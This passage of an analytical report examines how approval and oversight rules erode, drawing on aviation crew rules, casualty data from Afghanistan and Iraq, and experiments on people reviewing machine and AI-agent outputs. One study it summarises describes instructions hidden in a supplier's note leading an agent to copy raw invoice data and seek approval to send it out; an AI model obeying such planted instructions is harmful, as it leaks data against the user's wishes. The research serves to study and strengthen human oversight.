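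Aircraft manufacturers have proposed relaxing the two-pilot requirement so that one pilot can fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that some can rest, and the proposal aims to reduce their number. Flying with one pilot from take-off to landing might follow later. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether either arrangement could be as safe as flying with two pilots.

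The researchers, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on a large survey, interviews with industry and two sets of simulator experiments. Their main concerns about the cruise proposal were these:

- **Cross-checking.** A pilot flying alone has nobody to catch a slip. In one simulated emergency the lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the error came to light only when the other pilot returned and they went through the decision together.
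- **Waking up.** People think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. The trial procedure barred the returning pilot from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes, but most crews had trouble following it. Pilots found it especially unrealistic when the person waking up was the captain.
- **Sudden illness.** In an earlier simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no sensors that matched a human colleague.
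- **Toilet breaks.** Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average, and the simulated period alone lasted two and a half.

Some results were more favourable. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been woken, although that pilot was already back in the cockpit when the fire began. The second finding on the list may matter most for the study of drift, because before anyone adopted a replacement rule, the researchers tested whether people would obey it. They expected low compliance in a real emergency.

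Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is weaker than finding the arrangement dangerous. Manufacturers had not shared details of some of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so the researchers could not judge those systems. But the manufacturers had to show that one pilot was as safe as two, and without that evidence the two-pilot rule stayed in place. When the Trump administration dropped the contact rule for air strikes in 2017, no outside body could require a similar demonstration.

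EASA accepted the conclusion. It now plans to develop and evaluate new cockpit technology in ordinary two-pilot flights, and will consider smaller crews only if that experience shows a safety benefit. A justified relaxation ought to begin this way. FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, considers the idea of smaller crews stalled for now. Work on the technology continues, and in September 2026 the agency was moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

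Commercial pressure on the rule may be weaker than it looks. Rutten and colleagues expected little financial benefit unless regulators also let pilots work longer shifts, and they found no sign that regulators would. Airlines would also have to pay for new equipment and training. Unions also defend the rule. *Safety Starts With 2*, a campaign by the ITF, a federation of transport unions, calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation". Pilots' unions have jobs to protect as well as passengers, so they will object whenever a manufacturer proposes a change.

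### An exemption that failed

By contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let a single pilot fly some Cessna Citation business jets that would otherwise have needed two. The exemption lasted 40 years and covered about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). In September 2026 the agency withdrew it, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with its conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). There had also been fatal accidents (*FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets*, 2026). Within a month the head of the FAA supported looking for another way to allow single-pilot flights (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

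The same kind of regulator oversees airlines and business jets, so a regulator alone does not make people follow a rule. One likely difference is how easily others can see a breach. An airline that flew without a required pilot would have to hide it from its own crew, but a pilot flying alone can ignore the conditions of an exemption without anyone seeing.

### Possible reasons for stability

| Possible reason | US nuclear weapons | Airliners |
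|---|---|---|
| Physical enforcement | Yes, through separated keys and coded locks | No, one pilot can fly the aircraft |
| Outside regulator | Partly; a president imposed the locks, but the Pentagon runs the system | Yes |
| Same rule for all competitors | No | Yes, among airlines under the same regulator |
| Rare use | Yes for launches, no for handling | No |
| Catastrophic, visible failure | Yes | Yes |

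These two cases show that an approval rule can last without some of the factors that might seem necessary. The airliner rule lasted without physical enforcement, even though it applied routinely rather than rarely. The nuclear rules lasted without being shared by all competitors, since the United States adopted its locks without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. A shared rule may still matter where skipping the check would bring an advantage, as in the race model. A country gains nothing from an unauthorised launch, but an airline might gain by dropping a pilot if its rivals could not.

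Rare use may even make people less careful. The airmen at Minot moved missiles regularly but had no reason to expect that anyone would fire one, and attention to the work had declined since the Cold War. Rare use also makes the nuclear record hard to interpret. No commander since 1962 has lost a battle while waiting for a code, so the locks have never been tested under the kind of pressure that changed the rules in Afghanistan.

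Only the prospect of a catastrophic and visible failure is fully present in both cases. That prospect can't be enough to preserve a rule, because the managers who accepted damaged seals on the space shuttle faced it too. In aviation, even the memory of a recent crash did not preserve one check. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. Within days EASA recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, with a flight attendant filling in if a pilot stepped out. In 2016 it let airlines decide, and the main German airlines dropped the practice the following year. They argued that it brought risks of its own, so dropping it may have been justified.

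It is harder to tell whether an outside regulator helps preserve a rule. For both nuclear weapons and airliners, someone other than the people burdened by the check could insist on it. But senior leaders in Iraq and Afghanistan had the same authority, and they used it to loosen rules as well as to tighten them. EASA, unlike those leaders, required evidence of equal safety before a change. Kennedy set no such requirement, so the nuclear example cannot confirm that it is what preserves a rule.

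## What the casualty data show about loosening and restraint

EASA wanted proof that one pilot was as safe as two before relaxing a rule. General McChrystal had no comparable evidence when he tightened ISAF's rules in 2009. He believed that killing civilians brought more attacks on his troops, while his critics believed that holding fire got soldiers killed. By then ISAF was recording enough data on casualties and combat for researchers to test both beliefs, though the records had serious gaps.

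### Do civilian casualties lead to more attacks?

*The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) uses ISAF records from January 2009 to March 2010, which list 4,077 civilians killed or wounded in 2,118 incidents. Insurgents caused more than 86% of these casualties. The paper compares the records with 24,937 reports of gunfights, shelling and roadside bombs, by district and two-week period.

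A simple correlation would be weak evidence that civilian casualties lead to later attacks, because places with heavy fighting have more of both. The researchers therefore relied on the fact that chance largely determines whether a shell that misses its target hits a field or a family. A district's usual level of violence, the month and the recent trend in attacks together explained 63% of the variation in attacks, but only 3% of the variation in casualties caused by ISAF. That supports the idea that the casualties were close to random, though rare events are always hard to predict.

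They then sorted the district-fortnights into groups with similar recent histories of attacks and the same ethnic make-up and season. Within each group, they checked whether attacks rose more where ISAF had hurt more civilians. Of the 902 district-fortnights with civilian casualties, 148 had no casualty-free match in their group.

The pattern of any rise could also help to explain it. Condra and colleagues set out four rival mechanisms, each with its own prediction.

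| Mechanism | What happens after ISAF harms civilians | Expected effect on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Revenge | Victims' relatives and neighbours join the insurgents | A lasting rise, in the same district |
| Propaganda | News of the deaths helps insurgents recruit | A lasting rise, in other districts too |
| Information | Local people tell ISAF less about insurgents | A quick rise that soon fades |
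| Capacity | Insurgents have lost a valuable leader or weapons store, the kind of target for which ISAF risks harming civilians | A quick fall that soon fades |

In Afghanistan, attacks in a district rose slowly after ISAF hurt civilians there and stayed higher for months, peaking after about 14 weeks. Attacks did not rise in neighbouring districts, and the increase was almost entirely in areas dominated by Pashtuns, the ethnic group from which the Taliban mainly recruited. Condra and colleagues concluded that revenge was the best explanation. The difference between Pashtun and other areas is less certain than it looks, because ISAF hurt few civilians outside Pashtun areas, which left little to compare.

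### How large is the effect?

The paper's revised abstract and its conclusion say that a typical ISAF-caused incident, with two casualties, led to one more attack in an average district over the next six weeks. Its introduction says six. The appendix allows a check. There, one casualty per 1,000 residents goes with 0.031 extra attacks per 1,000 residents in each fortnight of a six-week window. Both figures are per 1,000 residents, so the size of the district cancels out. Two casualties over three fortnights then give

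2 × 0.031 × 3 ≈ 0.2 extra attacks

The estimates for windows starting one and two fortnights later are higher, at 0.083 and 0.097, which give 0.5 and 0.6 extra attacks. So the tables support a figure between 0.2 and 0.6. A figure of one is somewhat high, and six must be a mistake. An average district of 83,000 people had about seven attacks in six weeks, so six more after a typical incident would have nearly doubled the violence. Another estimate in the paper agrees with the lower range, linking ten casualties to about one extra bomb attack in two months, or 0.2 for two casualties.

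If insurgents caused more than 86% of the 4,077 casualties, ISAF caused fewer than 600. At 0.3 extra attacks per casualty, the top of the range, those casualties would account for fewer than 180 attacks in the following six weeks, which is under 1% of the fighting ISAF recorded. Even if the highest rate lasted six months, the share would be about 3%. Killing fewer civilians probably spared ISAF's troops some attacks, but not enough to make up for a policy that got many of them killed.

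There are also reasons to doubt the effect itself. The paper's regressions, a second method that doesn't use matched groups, show the lasting rise for bombs but not for all attacks together. The researchers sensibly prefer the figure for bombs because insurgents alone decide when to plant them. But they also tested whether future casualties "predicted" present attacks, which would suggest that something else was driving both. Once they allowed for past violence, all attacks together passed the test, but bombs failed one version of it, which casts doubt on the figure they prefer.

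A study summarised by Kolenda and colleagues challenges the revenge explanation more directly, finding that air strikes raised insurgent attacks for at least 90 days whether or not the strikes killed civilians. On this account, the Taliban were showing local people that bombing had not cowed them. If so, a commander would need to order fewer strikes to reduce attacks, whereas more careful strikes would be enough if Condra and colleagues are right.

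McChrystal tightened the rules on his own judgement and found statistical support for it only later. According to Felter and Shapiro, ISAF's advisers carried out the study in April 2010, nine months after he issued his directive, and then briefed him. He recalled that the study "really affected" him, and he concluded from it that violence made an area less stable whoever caused it.

### Iraqis informed less

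Condra and colleagues ran the same analysis on 168,730 attacks in Iraq between 2004 and 2008 and found that civilian casualties had no long-run effect on attacks. An earlier week-by-week analysis by two of them had found that attacks on American and allied forces rose in the week after those forces killed civilians and fell in the week after insurgents did.

The likely reason is that Iraqis changed what they were willing to report. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) uses declassified weekly counts of the tips that Iraqis gave the authorities, mostly through anonymous phone lines, in 13 provinces over 60 weeks in 2007 and 2008. A province supplied about 0.8 fewer tips the following week for each civilian killed by coalition forces, and about 0.5 more for each civilian killed by insurgents. Insurgents typically killed four civilians in a week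 when they killed any. That would bring two more tips, or roughly a tenth of a province's weekly average, and a single tip could lead to a large store of weapons.

The difference between 0.8 and 0.5 could be chance, but it is what one would expect if people weighed the danger of acting on their anger. An Iraqi angry with the Americans only had to keep quiet, while one angry with the insurgents had to risk being killed as an informer.

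Condra and colleagues suggest that insurgents had different needs in the two wars. Iraq's cities were full of troops who could act on a tip within days, so insurgents depended on their neighbours' silence. In rural Afghanistan, troops were sparse and the insurgents were short of fighters, so gaining recruits mattered more to them than keeping secrets. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess because there are only two wars to compare. On this evidence, General Chiarelli was right that mistaken shootings at Iraqi checkpoints harmed his troops, but the harm came mostly from losing civilians' tips.

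So even the same mistake by the same army had different consequences in the two countries. A commander deciding how much checking was worthwhile would have needed figures from his own war, but in both wars researchers produced them years after the fighting began.

### Orders or emphasis

Felter and Shapiro also plotted how many civilians ISAF killed or wounded per combat incident. The figure fell from about 0.04 in the first months of 2009 to 0.02. The insurgents' figure changed little over the same period, at about 0.15.

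The fall began in late May, before McChrystal took command in June and issued his directive on 2 July. Felter and Shapiro credit ISAF's commander with beginning to describe civilian casualties as a threat to the mission, but in late May the Senate had not yet confirmed McChrystal. Their chart uses a four-week moving average, which might blur the date by a couple of weeks, but hardly by the five weeks between late May and the directive.

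Something other than the directive must have started the fall. The air strike at Bala Baluk on 4 May had caused an outcry, and a week later the defence secretary announced that he was replacing General McKiernan. These events could have led officers in the field to show more restraint without any new order. Chance may also explain part of the fall, since casualties tend to drop after an unusually bad month, and the series, which starts only in January, is too short to rule this out.

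The fall in the rate was probably real, and not just the result of having more combat incidents to divide by. ISAF counted a roadside bomb as an incident even if no soldier fired a shot, so a summer with many bombs would lower the rate even if soldiers took no more care. But when incidents became less frequent again in the autumn, the rate did not go back up to 0.04. ISAF was also getting better at counting the people it hurt, which should have raised the recorded rate.

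ISAF's commanders had issued two earlier directives, in 2007 and 2008, but Kolenda and colleagues found no appreciable drop in harm by mid-2009. The drop that began in May 2009 started before the new directive was issued. This is decent evidence that attention from senior leaders reduced harm more than the wording of the directives did. The 2009 directive may still have helped, because attention fades when an outcry does, and a written order gave commanders something to train for and ask about a year later.

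The longer record of air strikes fits this account. Kolenda and colleagues divided the number of flights that released a weapon by the United Nations' count of civilians killed by those flights.

| Year | Flights that released a weapon | Civilian deaths | Flights per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2,050 | 359 | 5.7 |
| 2010 | 2,517 | 171 | 14.7 |
| 2011 | 2,678 | 187 | 14.3 |
| 2012 | 1,975 | 126 | 15.7 |
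| 2013 | 1,407 | 118 | 11.9 |
| 2014 | 1,136 | 104 | 10.9 |

Deaths halved between 2009 and 2010 although aircraft struck more often, so ISAF must have become more careful about each strike or chosen safer targets. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because 2009 included the Bala Baluk and Kunduz strikes, and a few very deadly strikes can change such a rate a lot. General Dunford kept his predecessors' procedures, yet the last two rows show the rate rising from one death for every 16 flights to one for every 11 by 2014. The numbers are small, and by then there were fewer troops on the ground to guide aircraft, but the rise is consistent with people following the procedures less closely while the text stayed the same.

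### Did restraint cost soldiers' lives?

American deaths in Afghanistan rose steeply as the restrictions came in, but the number of American troops also roughly tripled between 2008 and 2010, so deaths would almost certainly have risen under any rules. Critics blamed the restrictions. Kolenda and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the restrictions from the effect of the troop increase.

Kolenda and colleagues report that bombs and suicide attackers killed 265 Americans in 2010, 60% of those who died from hostile action. Air strikes can save soldiers pinned down in a firefight but seldom those who have already stepped on a bomb, so if restraint endangered troops, the effect should appear in deaths from ground fighting. Those deaths, relative to the number of American troops deployed, rose 19% between 2006 and 2010 and then fell 22% by 2012, leaving the rate about 7% lower than before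 the first directive. Kolenda and colleagues attribute the earlier rise to the new troops having to fight their way into Taliban strongholds in Helmand, Kandahar and Wardak.

They conclude "with high confidence" that the reforms did not put troops at greater risk. Larry Lewis, who analysed ISAF's casualty data for the US military, also found no added risk. But the published figures don't justify that much confidence. The critics would have predicted the rise up to 2010. They would also have predicted the fall after it, because General Petraeus removed the extra restrictions that some commanders had added in August 2010. The surge explains both equally well. General Allen tightened the rules in November 2011 and the death rate in 2012 was low, which fits the critics' view less well, but the hardest fighting of the surge was over by then.

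Dividing by the number of troops deployed is also a crude way to measure risk. A clerk at Bagram air base and a Marine in Helmand count equally, so the rate depends on how many troops were in combat units as well as how dangerous the combat was. Deaths per firefight would be a better measure. It would be better still to compare units that had added their own restrictions with units in similar places that had not. Petraeus found many of both kinds in 2010, but nobody seems to have recorded which units had added restrictions before he ended the practice.

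The contrary case rests mostly on soldiers' experiences. A British sergeant in Sangin, in Helmand, agreed that troops had killed too many civilians in the past but complained that "we are not allowed to shoot back". The Rangers who were refused a missile after one of them was badly wounded had a similar grievance. Such accounts can be true even if the average death rate did not change. Restraint may have led to some soldiers' deaths in firefights while preventing other deaths from attacks by angry villagers, and an average would show only the net effect.

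Felter and Shapiro, who favour restraint, also concede a drawback, which is that limits on firepower protected the Taliban as well as civilians. They think this probably contributed to a sharp rise in total civilian deaths during the first year of the policy, because the Taliban killed far more civilians than ISAF did. In that year, casualties caused by American, NATO and Afghan government forces fell by 28%. The share of civilian deaths caused by those forces fell from 39% in 2008 to 9% in 2012, but this often-quoted figure overstates ISAF's progress, since a share also falls when the other side kills more.

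However, the Taliban did not become deadlier to civilians in each fight, nor did they retreat into villages for shelter, as critics had warned they would. ISAF recorded fewer insurgent attacks within a kilometre of populated areas between January 2010 and October 2012. Aircraft also remained available, since flights in support of ground troops more than doubled between 2007 and 2010. This evidence is hard to reconcile with a large harm to soldiers, but there could easily have been a small one, and the expected benefit to soldiers was also small. McChrystal's stronger argument was that restraint would help keep the support of Afghans and their president, which none of these figures measures.

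### More strikes, or more harm from each strike?

The loosening of 2017 is a test in the opposite direction. *Afghanistan's Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes, 2017-2020* (Crawford, 2020) reported that American and allied air strikes killed 330% more civilians in 2019 than in 2016. The number of weapons aircraft released rose even faster over the same years.

| Year | Weapons released | Civilian deaths | Deaths per 100 weapons |
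|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,337 | 127 | 9.5 |
| 2017 | about 4,400 | 154 | 3.5 |
| 2018 | about 7,400 | 393 | 5.3 |
| 2019 | 7,423 | 546 | 7.4 |

Civilian deaths rose 4.3-fold from 2016 to 2019, reaching 546. Over the same period, the number of weapons dropped rose 5.6-fold while deaths per weapon fell by more than a fifth, so on this comparison the whole rise in deaths came from dropping more weapons. If each weapon had been as deadly in 2019 as in 2016, about 700 civilians would have died in 2019.

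The result is different with 2017 as the starting point. By 2019 the number of weapons released had grown by about 70%, but deaths per weapon had more than doubled. At the 2017 rate, the weapons released in 2019 would have killed about 260 people. Aircraft released almost the same number of weapons in 2019 as in 2018 but killed 39% more civilians.

The two components correspond to different kinds of loosening. When the Trump administration dropped the contact rule, it allowed more strikes but did not necessarily make each one more dangerous to civilians. It may even have made the average strike less dangerous at first, because strikes supporting troops under fire had long been the most likely to kill civilians. If the new strikes were mostly planned attacks on Taliban positions away from firefights, they would have lowered the average civilian harm per strike, which did fall in 2017.

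The later rise in deaths per weapon needs another explanation. Commanders may have accepted more risk to civilians, or run out of isolated targets and begun to strike nearer to villages. They may also have checked each target less carefully because they were handling more than five times as many weapons as in 2016. Crawford's figures don't show which of these happened, and only the first would be a change in the rules. They also don't isolate the effect of the new policy in 2017, because the administration changed the rules during the year. The 2016 rate is uncertain because it is based on only 127 deaths, so one especially deadly strike could have raised it noticeably.

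Crawford is right that many more civilians died after the rules changed, and the simplest explanation is that the rules allowed many more strikes. The 330% increase does not show that American forces became more careless with each strike, though the figures for 2018 and 2019 suggest that they may have. An official who watched only the total, or only the rate, would have missed one of these changes.

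### Two counts of the same dead

Colonel Sonny Leggett, the US military's spokesman, rejected Crawford's analysis, saying it relied on disputed data, AFP reported. The United Nations counted 546 civilians killed by international air strikes in 2019, while the US military counted 97. According to Gul, Leggett cited the United Nations in the same statement as evidence that harm from American strikes had "all but ceased" since February 2020, a period for which the UN's figures favoured him.

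There are honest reasons for such gaps. The military and the United Nations can disagree about who is a civilian. Kolenda and colleagues mention a taxi driver who had carried a fighter. The military classed the driver as a combatant, while the United Nations classed him as a civilian. UN investigators talk to witnesses, who may have reasons to describe a dead fighter as a farmer. The military relies heavily on aerial video, which often missed casualties in Afghanistan. After the Azizabad strike of 2008, the American military raised its figure from no more than five to 33 as it gathered more evidence, though this was still far below what others had counted.

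Even the data behind the research on revenge may have this problem. ISAF's records for the 15 months to March 2010 imply that it killed or wounded fewer than 600 civilians in total, and air strikes accounted for only about 6% of the women and children among them. The United Nations counted 359 people killed from the air in 2009 alone. If ISAF's records missed many of its worst strikes, Condra and colleagues were comparing some districts that had suffered a severe strike with others that had suffered a similar one that ISAF hadn't recorded. That would usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

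The choice of casualty count can reverse a decision about how much checking a strike needs. In 2019, about seven civilians were killed per 100 weapons by the UN's count, and just over one by the military's. In the invented example earlier, a review that cost $2 was worth keeping because it prevented an average loss of $5. A team that recorded only 97 of every 546 harms would value that review at about 89 cents and drop it. The team would be following the evidence it had, but an observer using the higher count would call the decision an erosion of oversight.

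Militaries tend to miss a larger share of civilian deaths when rules loosen, because there are more strikes to investigate and often fewer soldiers near them. A headquarters that always misses four deaths in five can still notice when deaths double, but a growing undercount can hide the increase. In Iraq and Syria, US Central Command had acknowledged 41 civilian deaths from 9,309 American strikes by May 2016, or one death for every 227 strikes, compared with one for every 14 in Afghanistan in 2011. Kolenda and colleagues doubted that the military had become 16 times better at sparing civilians with hardly any troops on the ground to guide its aircraft. The monitoring group Airwars put the civilian toll from coalition strikes at more than 1,000.

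Part of the gap came from how the command handled complaints. It looked into 45 allegations up to April 2015 and dismissed most of them as not credible within 48 hours, often because it had too little information to decide. An allegation dismissed for lack of information adds nothing to the official total, just as if the strike had hurt nobody. Commanders who see a low total have little reason to send investigators, and the total stays low if nobody investigates.

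## Experiments on people who check machines

Casualty records can show that a strike went wrong, but not how carefully an officer reviewed it before approving it. Experimenters can measure how carefully people review a machine's answers by deciding beforehand which answers will be wrong and counting how many of those the reviewer catches. They can therefore test whether reviewing gets worse while the rule requiring it stays the same.

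### Automation bias, attention and skill

People who work with an automated aid can miss a problem because the aid did not flag it (an error of omission), or follow the aid's advice even though other evidence shows it is wrong (an error of commission). Researchers count both as automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an early experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Students who had only their instruments responded far more reliably.

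Wrong suggestions from a machine can also mislead professionals. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

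Attention also tends to decline over a watch, so people looking out for rare events miss more of them as time passes. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem, which she called an irony of automation. A machine that handles the routine cases deprives its supervisor of practice, so the better the machine, the less prepared the supervisor is when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents now have this effect on the people who oversee them. Bias can appear with the first suggestion and attention can fade within an hour, but skills decay much more slowly, so most experiments, which last about an hour, are too short to detect the loss.

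### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people check a more reliable machine less. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, on mathematical ability alone. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone, and the others received AI recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or practically always. Those with AI knew how accurate it was, practised with it, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

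A simplified version of his model shows how a better machine could lead to worse decisions. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and a careful check takes effort worth 0.2 but always gives the right answer. Checking is then worth 0.8. Blindly following a machine that is right 75% of the time is worth 0.75, so the recruiter checks every application and makes no mistakes. With a machine that is right 85% of the time, blind following is worth 0.85. The recruiter stops checking and is better off than before, but the employer is worse off because 15% of the decisions are now wrong.

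The recruiters' effort changed much as the model predicts. Those working alone spent about 20 seconds on each application, those with the 75% AI about 30 seconds, and those with the 85% AI about 19. But accuracy barely differed between the two AI groups, at 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one, and that gap could easily be chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better only when Dell'Acqua weighted each decision by the recruiter's stated confidence, and even that difference was only marginally statistically significant.

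Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, pointed out that the better AI would have scored 85% by itself, so the recruiters who used it lost more than ten points by overruling it. In Dell'Acqua's model, effort produces the right answer, but recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. Getting reviewers to pay attention may not help when they are less accurate than the machine. A person who can only veto an agent's actions is in a better position, because refusing an action needlessly usually does far less harm than approving a harmful one.

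Collins also doubted that the accuracy result would replicate, though he was more confident in the findings on time and effort. The recruiters sped up in the second half of the task without becoming less accurate. Their attention may have held because every application required a real decision. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. They were clicking through prompts that were nearly all harmless.

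### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had ten seconds in the easier rounds and seven in the harder ones. After answering, most saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

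Participants changed their answers in 23% of cases. This figure understates how readily they deferred, because it includes cases where the recommendation already agreed with them. If right and wrong advice came equally often, the advice contradicted them in about half the rounds, and they switched in nearly half of those. But deferring was not always a mistake, because their own answers were barely better than guessing. They had averaged 2.65 correct out of five in the practice rounds, which had no time limit.

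People switched three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Time pressure may have contributed, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and came last, so the experiment cannot separate these causes. People also deferred to a human analyst, and did so more than to the AI when Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as extensively tested. The F-15 crews at Kunduz had similarly deferred to a human controller.

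Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people defer to it most. Those with the least background switched to the AI's answer 20% of the time, those in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz (2026) still expects experience with AI to make automation bias less likely. The results at the upper end of the scale are weak evidence for that, because the scale combined familiarity, experience and two quiz questions, and only 25 people answered both questions correctly.

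### Wrong answers from a language model

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the first of three experiments, some of the 359 participants worked alone and others could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had set up to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting one on others. Those with access consulted it a little over half the time, and when they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

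The 80% figure covers only people who chose to ask, who may have been the least sure of themselves. A fairer comparison includes everyone, whether or not they asked. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to the AI solved 71% when it was set to be right and 31% when it was set to be wrong, and they were more confident overall. Their average across right and wrong advice was about 51%, so relying on an assistant that was wrong about half the time still slightly improved their scores. Such reliance is much more dangerous in an approver, whose job is to catch the machine's errors.

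### Approving an agent's requests

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless by themselves. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer cannot tell from the request that sending the file would break the user's instructions.

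Each of 80 volunteers made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. The researchers divided the volunteers among four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
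| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Even a perfectly attentive person would have approved some of the requests in the first row, because the prompt left out the facts that made them unsafe. Many of the approvals in that row had nothing to do with fatigue or automation bias. A review that leaves out such facts is weak from the start, even without drift.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Stating the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by a further eight points, but with 20 people per display that could be chance. When the violation depended on several steps in sequence, the last two displays did equally badly, with reviewers approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each. Reviewers also found the best display considerably more demanding than the short prompt, and it took them twice as long, so a person could answer only about 110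 an hour instead of about 220. A manager who wants safer approvals must therefore employ more reviewers or send them fewer requests.

Hossain and colleagues also tested an automated monitor that traced where each file's contents came from. It detected 89% of 120 violations, and when they let it block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43% to 5%. As with Anthropic's classifier, the program seems to have caught more than people did, though here the program and the people faced different tests.

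### Checking work that looks finished

Some reviewers see only the finished result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it made an error that an automatic check caught, and in two it made an error that the check missed. The instructions warned participants that a passing check did not prove the code correct.

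Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks. When they missed it, they usually still rated their confidence at four or five out of five. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than the required check, but often the extra work could not have revealed the error. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again would not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it.

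Nearly all of this work would have passed an audit that only counted checks, but programming skill mattered more than the amount of checking. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and the six beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Horowitz may therefore be too hopeful if people gain experience with AI while losing practice at the task itself. The groups were small, but the pattern is what we would expect from Bainbridge's irony.

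### More requests can mean less safety

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending every action to a person for review can be less safe than sending only some, because each request uses up the reviewer's attention. In its demonstration with a reviewer who tires, safety peaks below full review.

A filter that misses some harmful actions can still make people safer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, five of them harmful, and a filter flags 50 as suspicious, including four of the harmful ones. A reviewer who sees only those 50 catches 60% of the harmful actions among them, or 2.4 a day. A reviewer who sees all 500 gets so tired that the rate falls to 20%, or one a day.

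People disagree, though, about what counts as suspicious. When reviewers in the same study labelled 125 agent actions, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A team that wants fewer interruptions can therefore find reasonable people to support a wide range of thresholds, so a reduction in requests that starts out justified could easily end up eroding oversight.

### Accountability for outcomes and for methods

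Skitka and her colleagues tried to reduce automation bias by making people accountable. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported benefits among people who saw themselves as accountable. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and strategies did better, whatever the researchers had told them, so making people accountable evidently does not guarantee that they feel accountable. The researchers noticed the link between feeling accountable and doing better only afterwards, and it may simply mean that careful pilots also feel responsible.

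Paying people for good outcomes also has limited effects. Shaw and Nave found that people continued to adopt wrong answers even when they could earn money for being right and learned their result after each puzzle. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. A reviewer who won't say "I don't know" will not pass a doubtful approval request to someone better informed.

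Accountability for outcomes is especially weak when harm is rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything has a 90% chance of handling 100 requests without approving a harmful one. Accountability for the process means examining how a person decided, regardless of the outcome. General Allen did this in Afghanistan when he ordered investigations of apparent breaches that had hurt nobody. The pilots felt responsible for both their results and their methods, so that experiment cannot show which matters more. The programming study suggests that anyone judging methods must look at whether a check could have found the error. Otherwise, people can satisfy the judge by rerunning the supplied example.

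### Remedies that researchers have tried

Managers could plant errors among real requests to keep reviewers alert, and the visible failures in the programming study give some idea of how well this might work. People fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible one, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive because those 11 tasks came from six people. If it holds up, a planted error would keep reviewers alert only briefly, and managers would have to plant them constantly.

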